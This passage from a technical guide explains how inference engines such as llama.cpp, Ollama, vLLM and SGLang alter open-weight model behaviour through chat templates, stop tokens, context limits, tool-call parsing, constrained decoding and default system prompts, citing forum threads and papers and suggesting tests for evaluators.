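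The older function in the llama.cpp library does not run Jinja, so it has to guess the format. According to a copy of its source code, *llama chat*, it searches the template for strings typical of known formats, then applies a built-in C++ version of the format they suggest. It tells some Mistral formats apart by looking for a space before the instruction marker. Any other rule in the template, such as one that removes old reasoning from the history, has no effect unless the C++ version includes it.

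Even an engine that runs the Jinja template may run it differently from Python. In *Fixed jinja chat templates for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 & 3.8*, scchow distributes corrected templates by Frédéric Guigand and other volunteers. They report that minja, a C++ Jinja interpreter, can silently drop a message's entire text when the template deletes a control tag at the very beginning of it. Their templates avoid the bug by splitting the text at the tag and joining the pieces. They also report that the official Qwen 3.8 template stops with an error if the caller turns reasoning off. These are the volunteers' own claims, and their 101 tests check the text the template produces, not whether the model answers better. The package also includes a useful script that reports which template version a model folder or GGUF file contains.

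In the 2026 thread *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a user who had noticed odd behaviour in many models investigated a quantized Gemma 4. When Ollama downloads a GGUF file directly from Hugging Face, the site also sends a separate file with a template in Ollama's own template language. For this model, the separate file was 159 bytes long, and Ollama used it instead of the full Jinja template in the GGUF file.

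The short template has places only for a system message, a user message and a reply. It puts the BOS marker inside the part that handles the system message, so a conversation without a system message gets a BOS marker only if Ollama adds one. The user found the same problem in files from several large publishers of quantized models. The version in Ollama's own library did not have the problem, because Ollama formats that version's prompts with code written for Gemma 4.

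The user's evidence for the cause is good, since anyone can download the 159-byte file and compare it with the template in the GGUF, but it includes no measurement of the effect. A long explanation later in the thread, most of which reads as machine-written, attributes the problem to the step that converts the template. This is plausible, because the documentation for *ollama utils*, Hugging Face's conversion tool, lists cases in which programmers need to write a template by hand. One is a template that changes earlier messages as the conversation grows, as DeepSeek's does when it removes the reasoning from previous replies.

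The simplest fix is to use the model from Ollama's library. An operator who needs a particular quantized file can import it with a Modelfile, but must supply a complete template in Ollama's template language. `ollama show --modelfile` displays the template that Ollama will apply.

**vLLM.** In *Why is there no effect after changing chat template file?*, a user of a reasoning model wanted an empty reasoning block in every prompt and edited the template in Hugging Face's download folder, where vLLM had stored the model. The user reports that the edit had no effect, but that writing a separate file and naming it at launch worked. The forum's bot replied that vLLM ignores edits to the downloaded copy. A later reply corrected this, saying that a restart should load the edited file unless transformers overwrites it first. The thread doesn't establish why the edit had no effect. A template named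 at launch is easier to manage, and the operator can keep it under version control.

vLLM also inherits whatever limits the developer's template has. In *Qwen 3 VL System Prompt*, a user who sent two system messages concluded that the second was being dropped. A reply explained that vLLM uses the default template from Hugging Face and suggested editing it to handle more than one system message. The user gave no measurements, but this kind of loss is easy to confirm by looking for the second message among the token IDs.

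**InternVL3** is a family of open models from the research group OpenGVLab that read images as well as text. In *Using InternVL3 to perform OCR tasks yields worse results in vLLM*, a user reports that the same model read text in images significantly worse in vLLM than in LMDeploy, with settings as similar as they could make them. The post gives no scores. The forum's bot blamed a faulty template that the developers had since fixed, but the user already had the corrected version, and the thread ends there.

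The user had confirmed that vLLM loaded the correct template, but this doesn't show that LMDeploy used the same one. LMDeploy users who follow InternVL's deployment guide select a built-in template named "internvl2_5", so the two engines probably didn't use the same template file. The engines may also prepare images differently. Comparing the rendered prompts would have tested for a template difference, and comparing the processed images would have tested for a difference in image preparation.

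The format of a message's content can also cause errors in the prompt. OpenAI's request format, which most servers copy, allows this content to be plain text or a list of parts. According to a comment in LMDeploy's source code, LMDeploy puts only the first element of such a list into the template, so an application that splits its instructions into two text parts may lose the second. In *fix chat_template*, dingmin123 found that the template for the 2-billion-parameter InternVL3 failed on system messages in this format under vLLM 0.22.1, and proposed a corrected template.

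### Tokens that end a turn

Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, shows how a fix that looks correct can introduce a new fault. Two tokens can end its replies, an end-of-turn marker (ID 100265) and an end-of-text marker (ID 100257). Microsoft's original tokenizer used the end-of-text marker as the beginning-of-sequence (BOS), end-of-sequence and padding token.

In *Phi-4 Finetuning + Bug Fixes by Unsloth* (2025), Unsloth's founders, Daniel and Michael Han, identified several problems with Phi-4. The end-of-sequence token should have been the end-of-turn marker but was set to a different one, so replies could end with both markers visible. The template also added the generation prompt every time, even when it was not requested. In *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison credits this work with explaining the stray end-of-turn markers he had noticed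 in his own experiments.

The padding problem affects anyone who trains Phi-4 further. Padding tokens fill short examples up to a common length, and the training program ignores them when it computes the model's error. If the same token marks both padding and the end of a sequence, the program also ignores the token that ends each reply, and the new model may never learn to stop. Correcting the tokenizer after training does not fix this, because the fault is in the weights.

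The evidence that the fixes improved answers is mostly anecdotal. The Hans cite Reddit users, one of whom saw better results on a private multiple-choice test. They also cite a public leaderboard on which their version did as well as Microsoft's or better. But they had also converted the model to the Llama architecture, so the leaderboard result doesn't show the effect of the tokenizer fixes alone.

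In *Suggested tokenizer changes by Unsloth.ai*, gugarosa, from Microsoft's team, opened the change and ran extra tests before merging it. A commenter asked whether a new end token could make replies stop early or become incoherent. gugarosa answered that Microsoft had fine-tuned with the end-of-turn marker, but that the model retained some information about the end-of-text marker from pretraining, which could cause such problems.

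A later proposal on Microsoft's model page reported the effect of a missing stop token. Since the merge, the file of recommended generation settings had listed only the end-of-turn marker as a stop token. After the sentence "The capital of France is Paris.", the model gave the end-of-text marker a probability of 0.72 and the end-of-turn marker 0.27. Greedy decoding therefore chose the end-of-text marker, which did not stop the engine, and the engine generated unrelated text until it reached the length limit. At temperature 1, about seven replies in ten would continue past that point.

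The proposal's author got the same failure in transformers 4.47 and 5.13 and in vLLM 0.18.0 and 0.24.0, and vLLM's output matched transformers' byte for byte. Comparing the engines would not have revealed the fault, because both read the same faulty file. The proposal restores both stop tokens and keeps the other corrections. An operator can also add 100257 as a stop token in the engine's settings or in each request. The probabilities come from a single short answer, and the author suggests that short replies are the typical case, so they do not show how often longer replies run on.

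### Copies and conversions

Corrections don't spread automatically to copies of a model. After Microsoft merged the Phi-4 changes, a user pointed out in *Unsloth Tokenizer Bug Fizes* that a modified version still had the old tokenizer. Its maintainers updated it but had not yet verified the result. Quantized copies have the same problem. Red Hat's quantized Gemma 4 has its own copy of the chat template, and bdellabe, from Red Hat, added nine lines to it in *Update chat_template.jinja*. An evaluator testing a derived model should take the reference list from the latest version of the original developer's files and note which revision that was.

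Conversion can also damage a correct tokenizer. A model card on the site of the hosting company FriendliAI describes a model whose tokenizer file contained a truncation limit of 2,048 tokens. Somebody had apparently processed data at that length and then saved the tokenizer with the setting still on. The tokenizer cut longer requests to that length before they reached the model, with no visible sign in text requests. Requests with images larger than about 1,500 by 1,500 pixels did fail, because the cut removed some of the placeholders that stand for parts of the image and the count no longer matched. vLLM then displayed a general message about the image processor that did not reveal the cause. The repair changed one field in one file and did not touch the weights or the template.

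Comparing token IDs for a short chat would have missed this. The evaluator should also run both tokenizers on a few long documents and on text that converters tend to handle badly, such as source code, repeated spaces and languages other than English.

### When the conversation doesn't fit

The engine also limits how many tokens it will hold at once, and the prompt and the reply share this limit, called the context length. Models usually support far more than an engine allows by default, because a longer context takes more memory. Ollama chooses the default according to the memory on the graphics card, as this table from Ollama's *Context length* page shows:

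| Graphics memory | Default context |
|---|---|
| Under 24 GiB | 4k tokens |
| 24 to 48 GiB | 32k tokens |
| 48 GiB or more | 256k tokens |

Two people who run the same command on a laptop and a workstation can therefore have context lengths that differ by a factor of 64. Ollama's *FAQ* still gives 4,096 tokens as the default for everyone, so `ollama ps`, which displays the length in use, is more reliable than either page. tidely, in *ollama*, notes that version 0.6.7 raised the default from 2,048 to 4,096. tidely was correcting an application that still assumed 2,048 more than a month after the release, so a client program can assume the wrong limit even when the server uses the right one.

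A llama.cpp manual page from late 2025, distributed by Debian, gives a default context size of 4,096 tokens, and setting the value to 0 loads the model's own limit. Other builds may differ. Docker's *Configuration options* describes a tool that can run either llama.cpp or vLLM, with a default context of 4,096 tokens for llama.cpp and the model's maximum for vLLM. With these defaults, an operator who switches engines in that tool would also change how much of the conversation fits in the model's context.

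When a conversation outgrows the context, many chat engines drop the oldest messages, and the user gets a normal reply from a model that no longer has the early instructions. llama.cpp has a setting for how many tokens to keep from the start of the prompt, but Debian's manual lists its default as 0, so by default it does not protect the system message. Other engines or versions reject the request, which is less convenient but much easier to notice.

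Reasoning models reach the context limit sooner because their reasoning takes up space. Pape and colleagues gave theirs a context of 34,816 tokens, enough for the full output allowance and a prompt of about 2,000 tokens. On a card with 24 GiB of memory, Ollama's default context would leave no room for the prompt if the model used its full output allowance. Ollama recommends at least 64,000 tokens for web search, coding tools and agents.

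Most published accounts of problems caused by short contexts are anecdotes. *How to increase Ollama context length*, from The Autodidacts, describes a small text-recognition model that returned nothing with a 4,096-token context. Setting the environment variable that Ollama documents had no effect, so the writer had to change the length another way.

A quick test for discarded messages is to put an unusual fact in the first message, add several thousand tokens of ordinary text, and ask for the fact at the end. The evaluator should also watch the prompt token count as the conversation grows. If it stops rising or suddenly falls, the engine has started to discard messages. The count is better evidence than the recall test, since a model can fail to recall a fact that is still in its context.

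## Checking tool calls and output parsing

A language model can't run a tool. It writes a request as text, the application runs the tool, and the result goes into the next prompt. This takes two conversions. The application sends a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a JSON schema for its arguments, and the chat template writes that list into the prompt. After the model replies, the tool-call parser turns any call in the text into structured data. *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) points out that both conversions happen outside the weights, so the template and the server's launch settings determine whether they happen.

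Parsing failures are easy to misread because the server typically returns a success code and an empty list of calls both when the parser misses a call and when the model doesn't make one.

### Kimi K2 on vLLM

Kimi K2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with a reputation for reliable tool use. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post on the engine's blog, an engineer describes running the K2-Vendor-Verifier, a set of about 4,000 requests for checking services that host the model, against vLLM 0.11.0. The post gives these results:

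| Setup | Calls attempted | Invalid calls | Successful calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | 1,286 | 0 | 1,286 |
| vLLM, first run | 248 | 30 | 218 |
| vLLM after the fixes, according to the post's table | 1,325 | 318 | 1,007 |
| vLLM after the fixes, according to the post's text | not given | 316 | 971 |

The post doesn't explain why it has two sets of final counts. In both sets, successful calls rose more than fourfold and about a quarter of the attempted calls were still invalid.

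The engineer first rendered the prompts outside vLLM with Kimi's own tokenizer and sent the finished text to the plain completion endpoint. Most of the failures disappeared, so the main fault had to be in how vLLM applied the template.

vLLM had been leaving out the generation prompt. For security reasons it passes a tokenizer's template function only those arguments that the function declares by name. Kimi's function accepted the generation-prompt switch through a catch-all for extra arguments, so vLLM dropped the switch without a warning. The prompt ended with the user's message, and the model often carried on in plain text instead of starting a reply. Moonshot fixed this by declaring the argument in the model's files, and the engineer proposed a change to vLLM that lets standard template arguments through.

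Another problem affected conversations that already contained a tool call. An assistant message that only calls a tool often has an empty string as its content, which vLLM converted into a list with one empty text part. Kimi's template expected a string, so it printed the list, including its brackets and quotation marks, into the prompt just before the earlier call. Moonshot changed the template to accept both forms.

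The parser was also too strict. Kimi is supposed to give each call an ID such as `functions.search:2`, and vLLM's parser got the function's name by splitting the ID at the full stop and then at the colon. Sometimes the model wrote only `search:2`, so the split failed and the parser discarded an otherwise valid call. According to Moonshot's team, the model often copies the short form from another system's earlier call in the conversation history. Moonshot's service renames old IDs before the model receives them, and the team advises other hosts to do the same. The engineer also proposed a more tolerant parser, and found that bad IDs became much rarer after the two prompt fixes.

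Most of the remaining errors seem to come from the model calling tools that the current request did not offer, such as an image generator that appeared earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which lets the model generate only the names of tools in the request. vLLM 0.11.0 had no equivalent. Moonshot's figure of zero invalid calls therefore reflects the weights, the ID renaming and the Enforcer together, and nobody should expect the weights alone to match it on another engine.

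The post reports that, after the fixes, the model's decisions about when to call a tool had a precision of 82% and a recall of 85%. It doesn't report how many calls each fix recovered.

### Parsers that expect another format

Kimi's parser was at least written for Kimi's format, but many models have no parser of their own, so operators pick the nearest one. Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, measured how this can affect Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a programming model, in vLLM 0.27.1. vLLM's documentation recommends the Hermes parser for the Qwen2.5 family. Hermes looks for JSON between a pair of tags, but the Coder model tends to omit the tags.

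With the recommended setup, the model scored 0.00 on two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool use. With a template and parser that a volunteer had written for the Coder models, it scored 0.96 on simple Python calls and 0.19 on multi-turn tasks. Wang and Sang then replaced the template and parser separately and together on 200 first requests. Neither change alone recovered any calls, but making both recovered 196.

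The model had been writing mostly good calls. A separate extraction program found 97 well-formed calls in 100 of the original replies, and 92 of them passed the benchmark's own checker. The researchers also found no bug in Hermes. None of the 4,254 saved replies from their experiments was one that the configured parser should have accepted but didn't.

The mismatch also distorted comparisons between models. The server reported no calls in 100 problems for any of the five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder from 1.5B to 32B, but the number of replies containing something like a call was 0 for the smallest model and 80 for the largest. Wang and Sang counted these replies with a text pattern that was right about nine times in ten, so the numbers are approximate, but the server clearly undercounted the largest model's calls the most.

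Repairing the interface doesn't guarantee that the model will solve more tasks. On 115 customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, the repair increased the calls executed for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B from 0 to 636, but solved tasks only rose from 7 to 10, which could easily be chance.

*IntentKV* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in SGLang, where a parser for the GLM-4.5 family produced garbage from the older GLM-4-9B-Chat. It also describes the reverse of Kimi's ID problem. SGLang created its own IDs for Mistral's tool calls, but Mistral's software accepts only nine-character alphanumeric IDs, so the second turn of every tool conversation failed with a server error.

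A chat template can lead a model to write tool calls that a parser can't read. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, found a GGUF template for Qwen2.5 7B whose example call had doubled braces. The model copied the braces, and the researchers' own engine could not parse any of the calls in 1,734 replies, though llama.cpp's parser could read them. With Llama 3.1 8B, llama.cpp returned a server error on 34 of 85 requests in a pilot because it could not parse the model's calls.

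Woo and colleagues set out to study how models recover from failed tool calls, but concluded that the engines' robustness mattered more. On one benchmark's tasks with no planned failures, Llama 3.3 70B passed 24% in llama.cpp and 82% in an engine the researchers had built. The comparison calls for some caution because the better engine is theirs, though they also report its faults.

Streaming, where the server sends the reply in small pieces as the model generates it, can break a parser that works on complete replies. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), some of vLLM's parsers assumed that each piece contained exactly one token. They could emit invalid tool calls when speculative decoding produced several tokens at a time, or when the server merged pieces because it was falling behind. The Laguna team contributed corrected parsers to vLLM. An evaluator who tests only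 unstreamed replies on an idle server would miss this fault.

### One request, four engines

Tang and Zheng sent the same request and tool list to four engines. In this table, "Text" means the server accepted the request and returned ordinary text without a structured call.

| Model | Ollama | llama.cpp | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | Text | Text | Refused | Text |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Structured call | Structured call | Not tested | Not tested |
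| Phi-3 mini | Refused | Text | Refused | Text |
| Gemma 3 270M | Refused | Text | Not tested | Not tested |

Ollama checks whether a model's template supports tools and refuses tool requests if it doesn't. llama.cpp ran the same weight files. vLLM refused the request because the operator has to turn on automatic tool choice and name a parser at launch. With both flags set and the Hermes parser, it accepted the request but returned no structured call for Qwen or Phi-3. Qwen wrote its call in a fenced block that the parser didn't extract, and Phi-3 wrote prose. SGLang accepts the request by default but also needs a named parser to recognise a call.

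A refusal should be easy to notice, because the server returns an error code and a message. But Tang and Zheng's test program, a modified version of an existing coding-agent benchmark, retried, gave up, and saved a generic error sentence as if the assistant had written it. Anyone who later counted tool calls turn by turn would have found none for Phi-3 and the Gemma 3 models and reported 0% ability, although the models had never run.

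The main experiment ran nine small local models in Ollama 0.30.8 on a task that needs several tool calls, with eight episodes per model at temperature 1. Tang and Zheng compared three ways of offering the tools. The native condition sends the list in the request's tools field. The second condition does that too, and adds a plain-text list of the tools and the required JSON format to the prompt. The text-only condition drops the field and has the test program find the calls in the model's text. The table shows the percentage of the model's turns that contained a valid call, averaged over episodes:

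| Model | Native | Native plus text | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 0 | 35 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 38 | 58 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 23 | 82 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 59 | 89 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 60 | 80 | 92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60 | 82 | 44 |
| Phi-3 mini | Refused | Not run | 38 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Refused | Not run | 100 |
| Gemma 3 270M | Refused | Not run | 38 |

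For the Qwen models, most of the improvement came from describing the tools and the format in the prompt. Llama 3.2 did best with both, and worst without the native format it was trained on. A single interface for all models would therefore favour some of them.

The individual percentages are uncertain. The weaker models produced only 8 to 16 turns each, and the 95% interval for Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B in the text-only condition runs from 9% to 59%. Pooling that model's turns instead of averaging over episodes would raise its score from 34% to 85%, because one 41-turn episode of repeated valid calls outweighs seven that failed almost immediately. Gemma 3 4B's 100% excludes the roughly half of its turns where it failed to respond. Llama 3.2 fell from 44% to 12% on a second task with four episodes, but the model got six out of six on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Tang and Zheng say that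 an earlier three-episode pilot showed a clean relationship with model size, which disappeared with eight episodes, and they draw no conclusions about size or model family. Their findings about refusals don't depend on these percentages, since Ollama refused the same models on all three tasks.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding can prevent malformed calls. The engine compiles a JSON schema into a grammar. Before it samples each token, it sets the logits of all tokens the grammar forbids to minus infinity, so the sampler cannot pick them. Moonshot's Enforcer works this way.

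vLLM now offers part of this. According to vLLM's *Tool Calling*, a page of its documentation, the engine enforces the schema when a request names a function or requires a call. When the model is free to choose, it does so only if at least one tool has the setting `strict: true`. In an earlier version of vLLM's *Tool Calling*, free choice had no enforcement at all. Free choice is the case that matters for the Kimi test, where about two thirds of the replies from Moonshot's service contained no call. NVIDIA's *structural tag*, which documents its serving software Dynamo, makes a similar distinction. Dynamo constrains Kimi K2 whenever a request requires or names a call, even if the operator has switched off optional guidance, but this exception does not cover free choice.

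The strict setting can prevent calls to tools that don't exist. Wang and Sang gave Llama 3.1 8B 100 programming problems and a single tool that runs tests. On 22 problems, the model tried to call the function it had been asked to write, such as a password checker, as though it were a tool. Better descriptions of the tool didn't help. Turning on `strict: true` removed all 22 wrong calls and raised the number of solved problems from 44 to 61.

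A call can satisfy the schema and still have the wrong arguments. In Verma's tests on BFCL, a schema constraint raised the share of well-formed calls from Qwen3-8B by 15.5 percentage points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5. It did not change accuracy for a Llama and a Mistral model whose calls were all well formed without it.

The constraint can also prevent a model from finishing a run. Tang and Zheng used Ollama to force a call to one of the available tools, and each of the nine local models produced a valid call in all eight trials. In a full agent run, though, the grammar required a call on every turn, so the weaker models could never finish. They ran for 600 to 900 turns, and Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B had reached 869 when the researchers stopped it.

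One remedy is to add a "no tool" option to the grammar. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) tested a grammar that allowed ten tool names or "None" on three Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters, in English and Korean, using 200 questions that needed a tool and 200 that didn't. On questions that needed no tool, accuracy was clearly lower than with free generation in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 percentage points, and clearly higher in none. On questions that needed a tool, the grammar improved accuracy in all six combinations. A router that receives only requests for tools would benefit from the constraint, but one that also gets ordinary questions might start calling tools it doesn't need.

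*Constrained Decoding* (2026) is more favourable, proving that constrained decoding does no harm if the prompt and the expected output format stay the same. Lee's prompts were identical, but free generation gave the model up to 256 tokens to explain its answer, while the grammar allowed only one short answer. The two results are probably compatible, because Lee's grammar also removed the model's room to reason.

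Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, found that several open-weight models stopped calling tools altogether when a request included both tools and a schema for the final answer, although each feature worked alone. In SGLang 0.5.9, they traced the cause to the schema, which required the reply to start with a brace. Qwen's tool calls start with a tag, so the engine blocked the first character of every call. Some models then invented search results. The researchers ran only five rounds per condition, but finding the blocked character does more to explain the result than extra rounds would. They recommend letting the model use tools without the schema, then applying the schema in a second pass.

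### The Harmony format of gpt-oss

OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a format called Harmony, which has more parts than most chat formats. OpenAI's guide to it warns that the models will not work correctly without it. Each message has a header, which names a role, and a body. If instructions conflict, the system role has priority over the developer role, followed by the user. The developer message holds what most people call the system prompt, along with descriptions of the application's tools in a notation similar to TypeScript. The system message holds the date, the reasoning level and the list of channels.

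The model puts each of its own messages in one of three channels. "Analysis" is for reasoning, "final" is for the answer, and "commentary" is mostly for tool calls. A call to a weather function has these parts:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Role | assistant |
| Channel | commentary |
| Recipient | `functions.get_current_weather` |
| Data type | A special "constrain" marker, then `json` |
| Body | `{"location":"San Francisco"}` |
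| End | A "call" marker, which tells the engine to stop |

The application runs the function and adds a message whose role is the function's name, and the model continues its reasoning with the result. A parser has to read all of this. According to Qualcomm's *vLLM Supports Tool Call Parsing*, vLLM needs two launch flags for it, `--tool-call-parser openai` and `--enable-auto-tool-choice`.

Two more markers can end a message. The "return" marker ends the final answer and signals the engine to stop, and the "end" marker closes other messages. When the application puts an old answer back into the prompt, it has to replace "return" with "end". OpenAI's rule about removing past reasoning applies only after a final answer. The model calls tools in the middle of a chain of thought, so it needs to keep its reasoning between a tool call and its result.

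In August 2025, soon after the release, users compared the published chat template with this guide in a discussion on the Hugging Face page of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*. The user zhuexe found three differences:

- The model can write a short message to the user before it calls a tool. The guide puts this in the commentary channel, but the template assumed that any text before a call was reasoning and put it in the analysis channel.
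- The template kept old reasoning in front of every earlier tool call, even after the model had given its final answer.
- The template wrote the word "json" in past calls without the constrain marker that the model itself produces.

Another participant noticed that the recommended generation settings file did not list the call marker as a stop token. The model therefore kept generating after a tool call, and the participant said it "kind of goes off the rails". Phi-4's missing stop token had a similar effect, and the operator can fix this problem the same way.

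A fourth complaint was that the template closed old answers with the end marker, while the guide asked for the return marker. An OpenAI employee replied that the guide was wrong and promised to correct it, and the current guide now has the template's rule. The employee also said that OpenAI's own rendering library adds the constrain marker only if the programmer asks for it, since calls to built-in tools tend not to have one. A Hugging Face maintainer said the template mostly followed the library's output because the written guide was still changing. The maintainer had proposed a fix for the old reasoning, but the default for the constrain marker remained unsettled in the thread.

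An evaluator thus had three references for one format, and none was reliable on every point. The library, which OpenAI recommends, is the best place to start, but the model's raw output is a useful check on it. When the template omits from the history a marker that the model generates, the history does not match what the model would have written.

The template's rule about end markers also caused a bug in llama.cpp. The template closes the last answer with the return marker if the generation prompt is off and with the end marker if it is on. llama.cpp cuts new text out of the formatted conversation by position. Because the two markers have different lengths, the cut landed inside the next start marker, and the model received a fragment of it. The 2025 llama.cpp commit *chat* fixed this by replacing the return marker during inference.

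### The order of tests

The first test leaves out the engine's template and parser. The evaluator renders a conversation, including the tool list, with the developer's template and sends it to the plain completion endpoint, keeping special tokens visible in the output. If the model doesn't write a call in the documented format, the parser isn't the problem. It is worth checking the rendered prompt for the tool list at this stage, because some templates ignore it. According to Wang and Sang, DeepSeek-Coder's template never includes it. The prompt token count can again reveal extra text. Woo and colleagues found that SGLang's version of one request for Llama 3.1 8B was 364 tokens longer than the other engines' versions.

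Next, the evaluator sends the same messages and tools through the chat endpoint and compares the parsed call with the raw one, checking the function's name, the arguments and the server's status code. Wang and Sang published a 98-line script that does much of this. As a positive control, it also repeats the request with a setting that requires a call. Success there doesn't prove that the parser works when a call is optional, since vLLM handles the two cases differently. The test set should include questions that need no tool, streamed replies, and the answer schema if the application uses one.

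The third test is a conversation with history, where two of Kimi's three faults arose. It should contain a past call with empty content, a tool result, an ID from another system, and a tool that the latest request no longer offers. It should also include a turn with several calls at once, because vLLM and SGLang rejected histories with such turns for Llama 3.1 8B in tests by Woo and colleagues. For a reasoning model, the evaluator should check that the reasoning before a call is still in the prompt when the result arrives. In the forum thread *What is the correct chat template when serving gemma4?*, a user reports that the template vLLM recommends for Gemma 4 lost the reasoning during tool calls in version 0.20.0, and that removing the template option fixed it. The only reply came from a bot, but anyone can check the claim by rendering the second turn with both templates and comparing the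 results.

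## Finding the default text and switches a template adds

An application that sends only a user's question may still give the model a system prompt, because many chat templates add one when the caller doesn't. The Qwen2.5 default is "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." According to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025), lines like this help a model answer questions about who it is. Qwen3 dropped the line and could still name its creator. An operator who moves from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 without setting a system prompt therefore changes the prompt along with the weights.

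### The system message in gpt-oss

The default text for gpt-oss is longer. Its system message contains an identity line, "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI.", a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, the date, the reasoning level and the channels of the Harmony format. A caller's system prompt doesn't replace any of this, because it goes into the developer message below. In a prompt posted in *Chat template differs from OpenAI's. Is it expected?*, the caller's only instruction, "Let's sing!", comes after all of these lines. To change the identity line, the caller has to set the template switch `model_identity`, which is listed with `reasoning_effort` and `builtin_tools` in a comment at the top of a copy of the template on Hugging Face.

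Different software can add different system messages to the same request. The table compares the official template (from Hugging Face's *Chat template cleanups + latest fixes*), Ollama's template (which users posted in a Hugging Face discussion) and the code in docs.rs' *chat-prompts*, a Rust library.

| Software | Current date in the prompt | Reasoning level if the request sets none |
|---|---|---|
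| Official template | Day of the request | medium |
| Ollama's template | Day of the request | medium |
| chat-prompts 0.35.2 | August 6, 2025 | medium |

By October 2026, the date in the library's default prompt was fourteen months old. A model that received it would probably get questions about people's ages or recent events wrong. Some Ollama users had a similar problem. One reported that the template's date function was unsupported, and another posted a copy of the template with August 5, 2025 typed in.

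The official template's prompt changes every day, so an evaluator who wants to repeat a test exactly should save the rendered prompt and reuse it.

Ollama's template also leaves out the reasoning line if the request turns thinking off, while the official template fills in a level whenever the caller gives none. A test of gpt-oss with thinking off in Ollama therefore uses a prompt that the official template wouldn't normally produce. The user who posted the "Let's sing!" prompt also found that Unsloth's templates for the two sizes of gpt-oss produced different prompts from the same conversation. The smaller model's prompt included an instruction about where to send tool calls, although it listed no tools.

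Closed models can receive hidden text too. Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API and got the right answer. When he added a system prompt whose only instruction was to speak French, GPT-5 gave the date in French, so his prompt had not replaced the hidden one. According to a reply written on OpenAI's behalf in OpenAI Developer Community's *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, the company appends a sentence about the knowledge cutoff to GPT-4o mini's system message because the model otherwise makes more mistakes about events of the past year.

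For an open-weight model, the evaluator can see the default text by rendering a single user message with no system message, then with an empty one, then with a short invented one. A missing system message and an empty one don't always have the same effect. A Llama 2 template posted on Hugging Face's forum adds the default when the system message is missing and a flag is on, but it treats an empty system message as the caller's own and leaves the default out. Searching the template for `default(` and `is not defined` also finds many of the values it fills in when the caller omits them. The evaluator then has to compare the rendered text with the token IDs from the running engine, which may use another template.

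### Switches for reasoning

A reasoning switch usually works by changing the prompt, so its default setting determines part of the default text. The effect can be large. For example, changing the reasoning line in gpt-oss's prompt moved its AIME 2024 score by almost 40 points.

Alibaba has changed the defaults between generations of its Qwen models. The table draws on Hugging Face's comparison of the older templates and on Qwen's model card for Qwen3.8 27B, from August 2026.

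| Model | Reasoning if the request sets nothing | Reasoning from earlier turns |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ | Always on | Removed |
| Qwen3 | Allowed, and the model decides | Removed up to the latest user message |
| Qwen3.8 27B | On, at the highest effort level (`xhigh`) | Kept |

QwQ's template opens a reasoning block at the start of every reply, so the model has to continue it. Qwen3's template adds one only if the caller sets `enable_thinking` to false, and that block is empty to signal that the reasoning is over.

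Qwen3.8 keeps the on/off switch and adds three effort levels, `low`, `medium` and `xhigh`, which work through plain English instructions. According to scchow's documentation, the text for `xhigh` begins "Reasoning effort is set to xhigh. Please think carefully through the task" and goes on to ask the model to check its assumptions. The text for `low` asks for brief thinking, and `medium` adds nothing. The template code quoted in a model card that Interfaze reproduces sets `xhigh` as the default. A request with no system prompt therefore still includes an instruction to think hard, and the caller has to choose `medium` to remove it.

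This default makes the model slow on a home computer. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, ran a four-bit version in LM Studio, a desktop application for running models. LM Studio's *Qwen3.8 27B* page shows the same defaults as Qwen's card. When he asked for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, the model took 21 minutes and used 22,276 reasoning tokens to produce 3,223 tokens of output. With reasoning off, it produced 3,715 tokens in 137 seconds, but the drawing was worse. A small web tool it wrote without reasoning also had boxes in the wrong place. These are single runs, and they are much stronger evidence of the default's effect on speed than of its effect on quality. Willison recommends starting with low effort or no reasoning.

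Users on Qwen's model page had similar complaints. One asked a simple question about software support, and the model made about fifty tool calls and used about 85,000 tokens. Another felt that the model thought less in Ollama than in vLLM but hadn't compared them strictly. A missing effort instruction in one of the prompts could explain the difference, and rendering both prompts would show whether it does.

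Engines and applications pass these settings differently. According to a proposal on Qwen's model page, every request fails with a server error when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, connects to Qwen3.8 through vLLM 0.27.1. Claude Code sends the effort level "high" by default and vLLM forwards it unchanged, but the template accepts only its own three names. The proposal would treat "high" as `xhigh`.

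A switch in the wrong place may be hard to notice. To turn reasoning off in vLLM, the caller puts `enable_thinking` inside `chat_template_kwargs`, but Qwen's own cloud service takes it at the top level of the request. A server that ignores fields it doesn't recognise would leave reasoning on and return a normal reply. The evaluator can check by sending the same question with the switch on and off and comparing the rendered prompts, or the number of reasoning tokens if the service hides its prompts.

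Qwen's card for the 27B model documents how to turn reasoning off, and the code that Interfaze reproduces adds the effort instruction only when reasoning is on. The error that scchow's package reports for requests with reasoning off may therefore come from an earlier revision or from the larger Qwen3.8 model.

Some effort settings change the tag that opens the reply and leave the system message unchanged. In *chat template.jinja*, a file on Hugging Face, high effort opens an ordinary reasoning block, and medium, the default, opens a "fast" one. An evaluator who compares only the beginning of two prompts would miss this difference.

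### When developers change the recommended prompt

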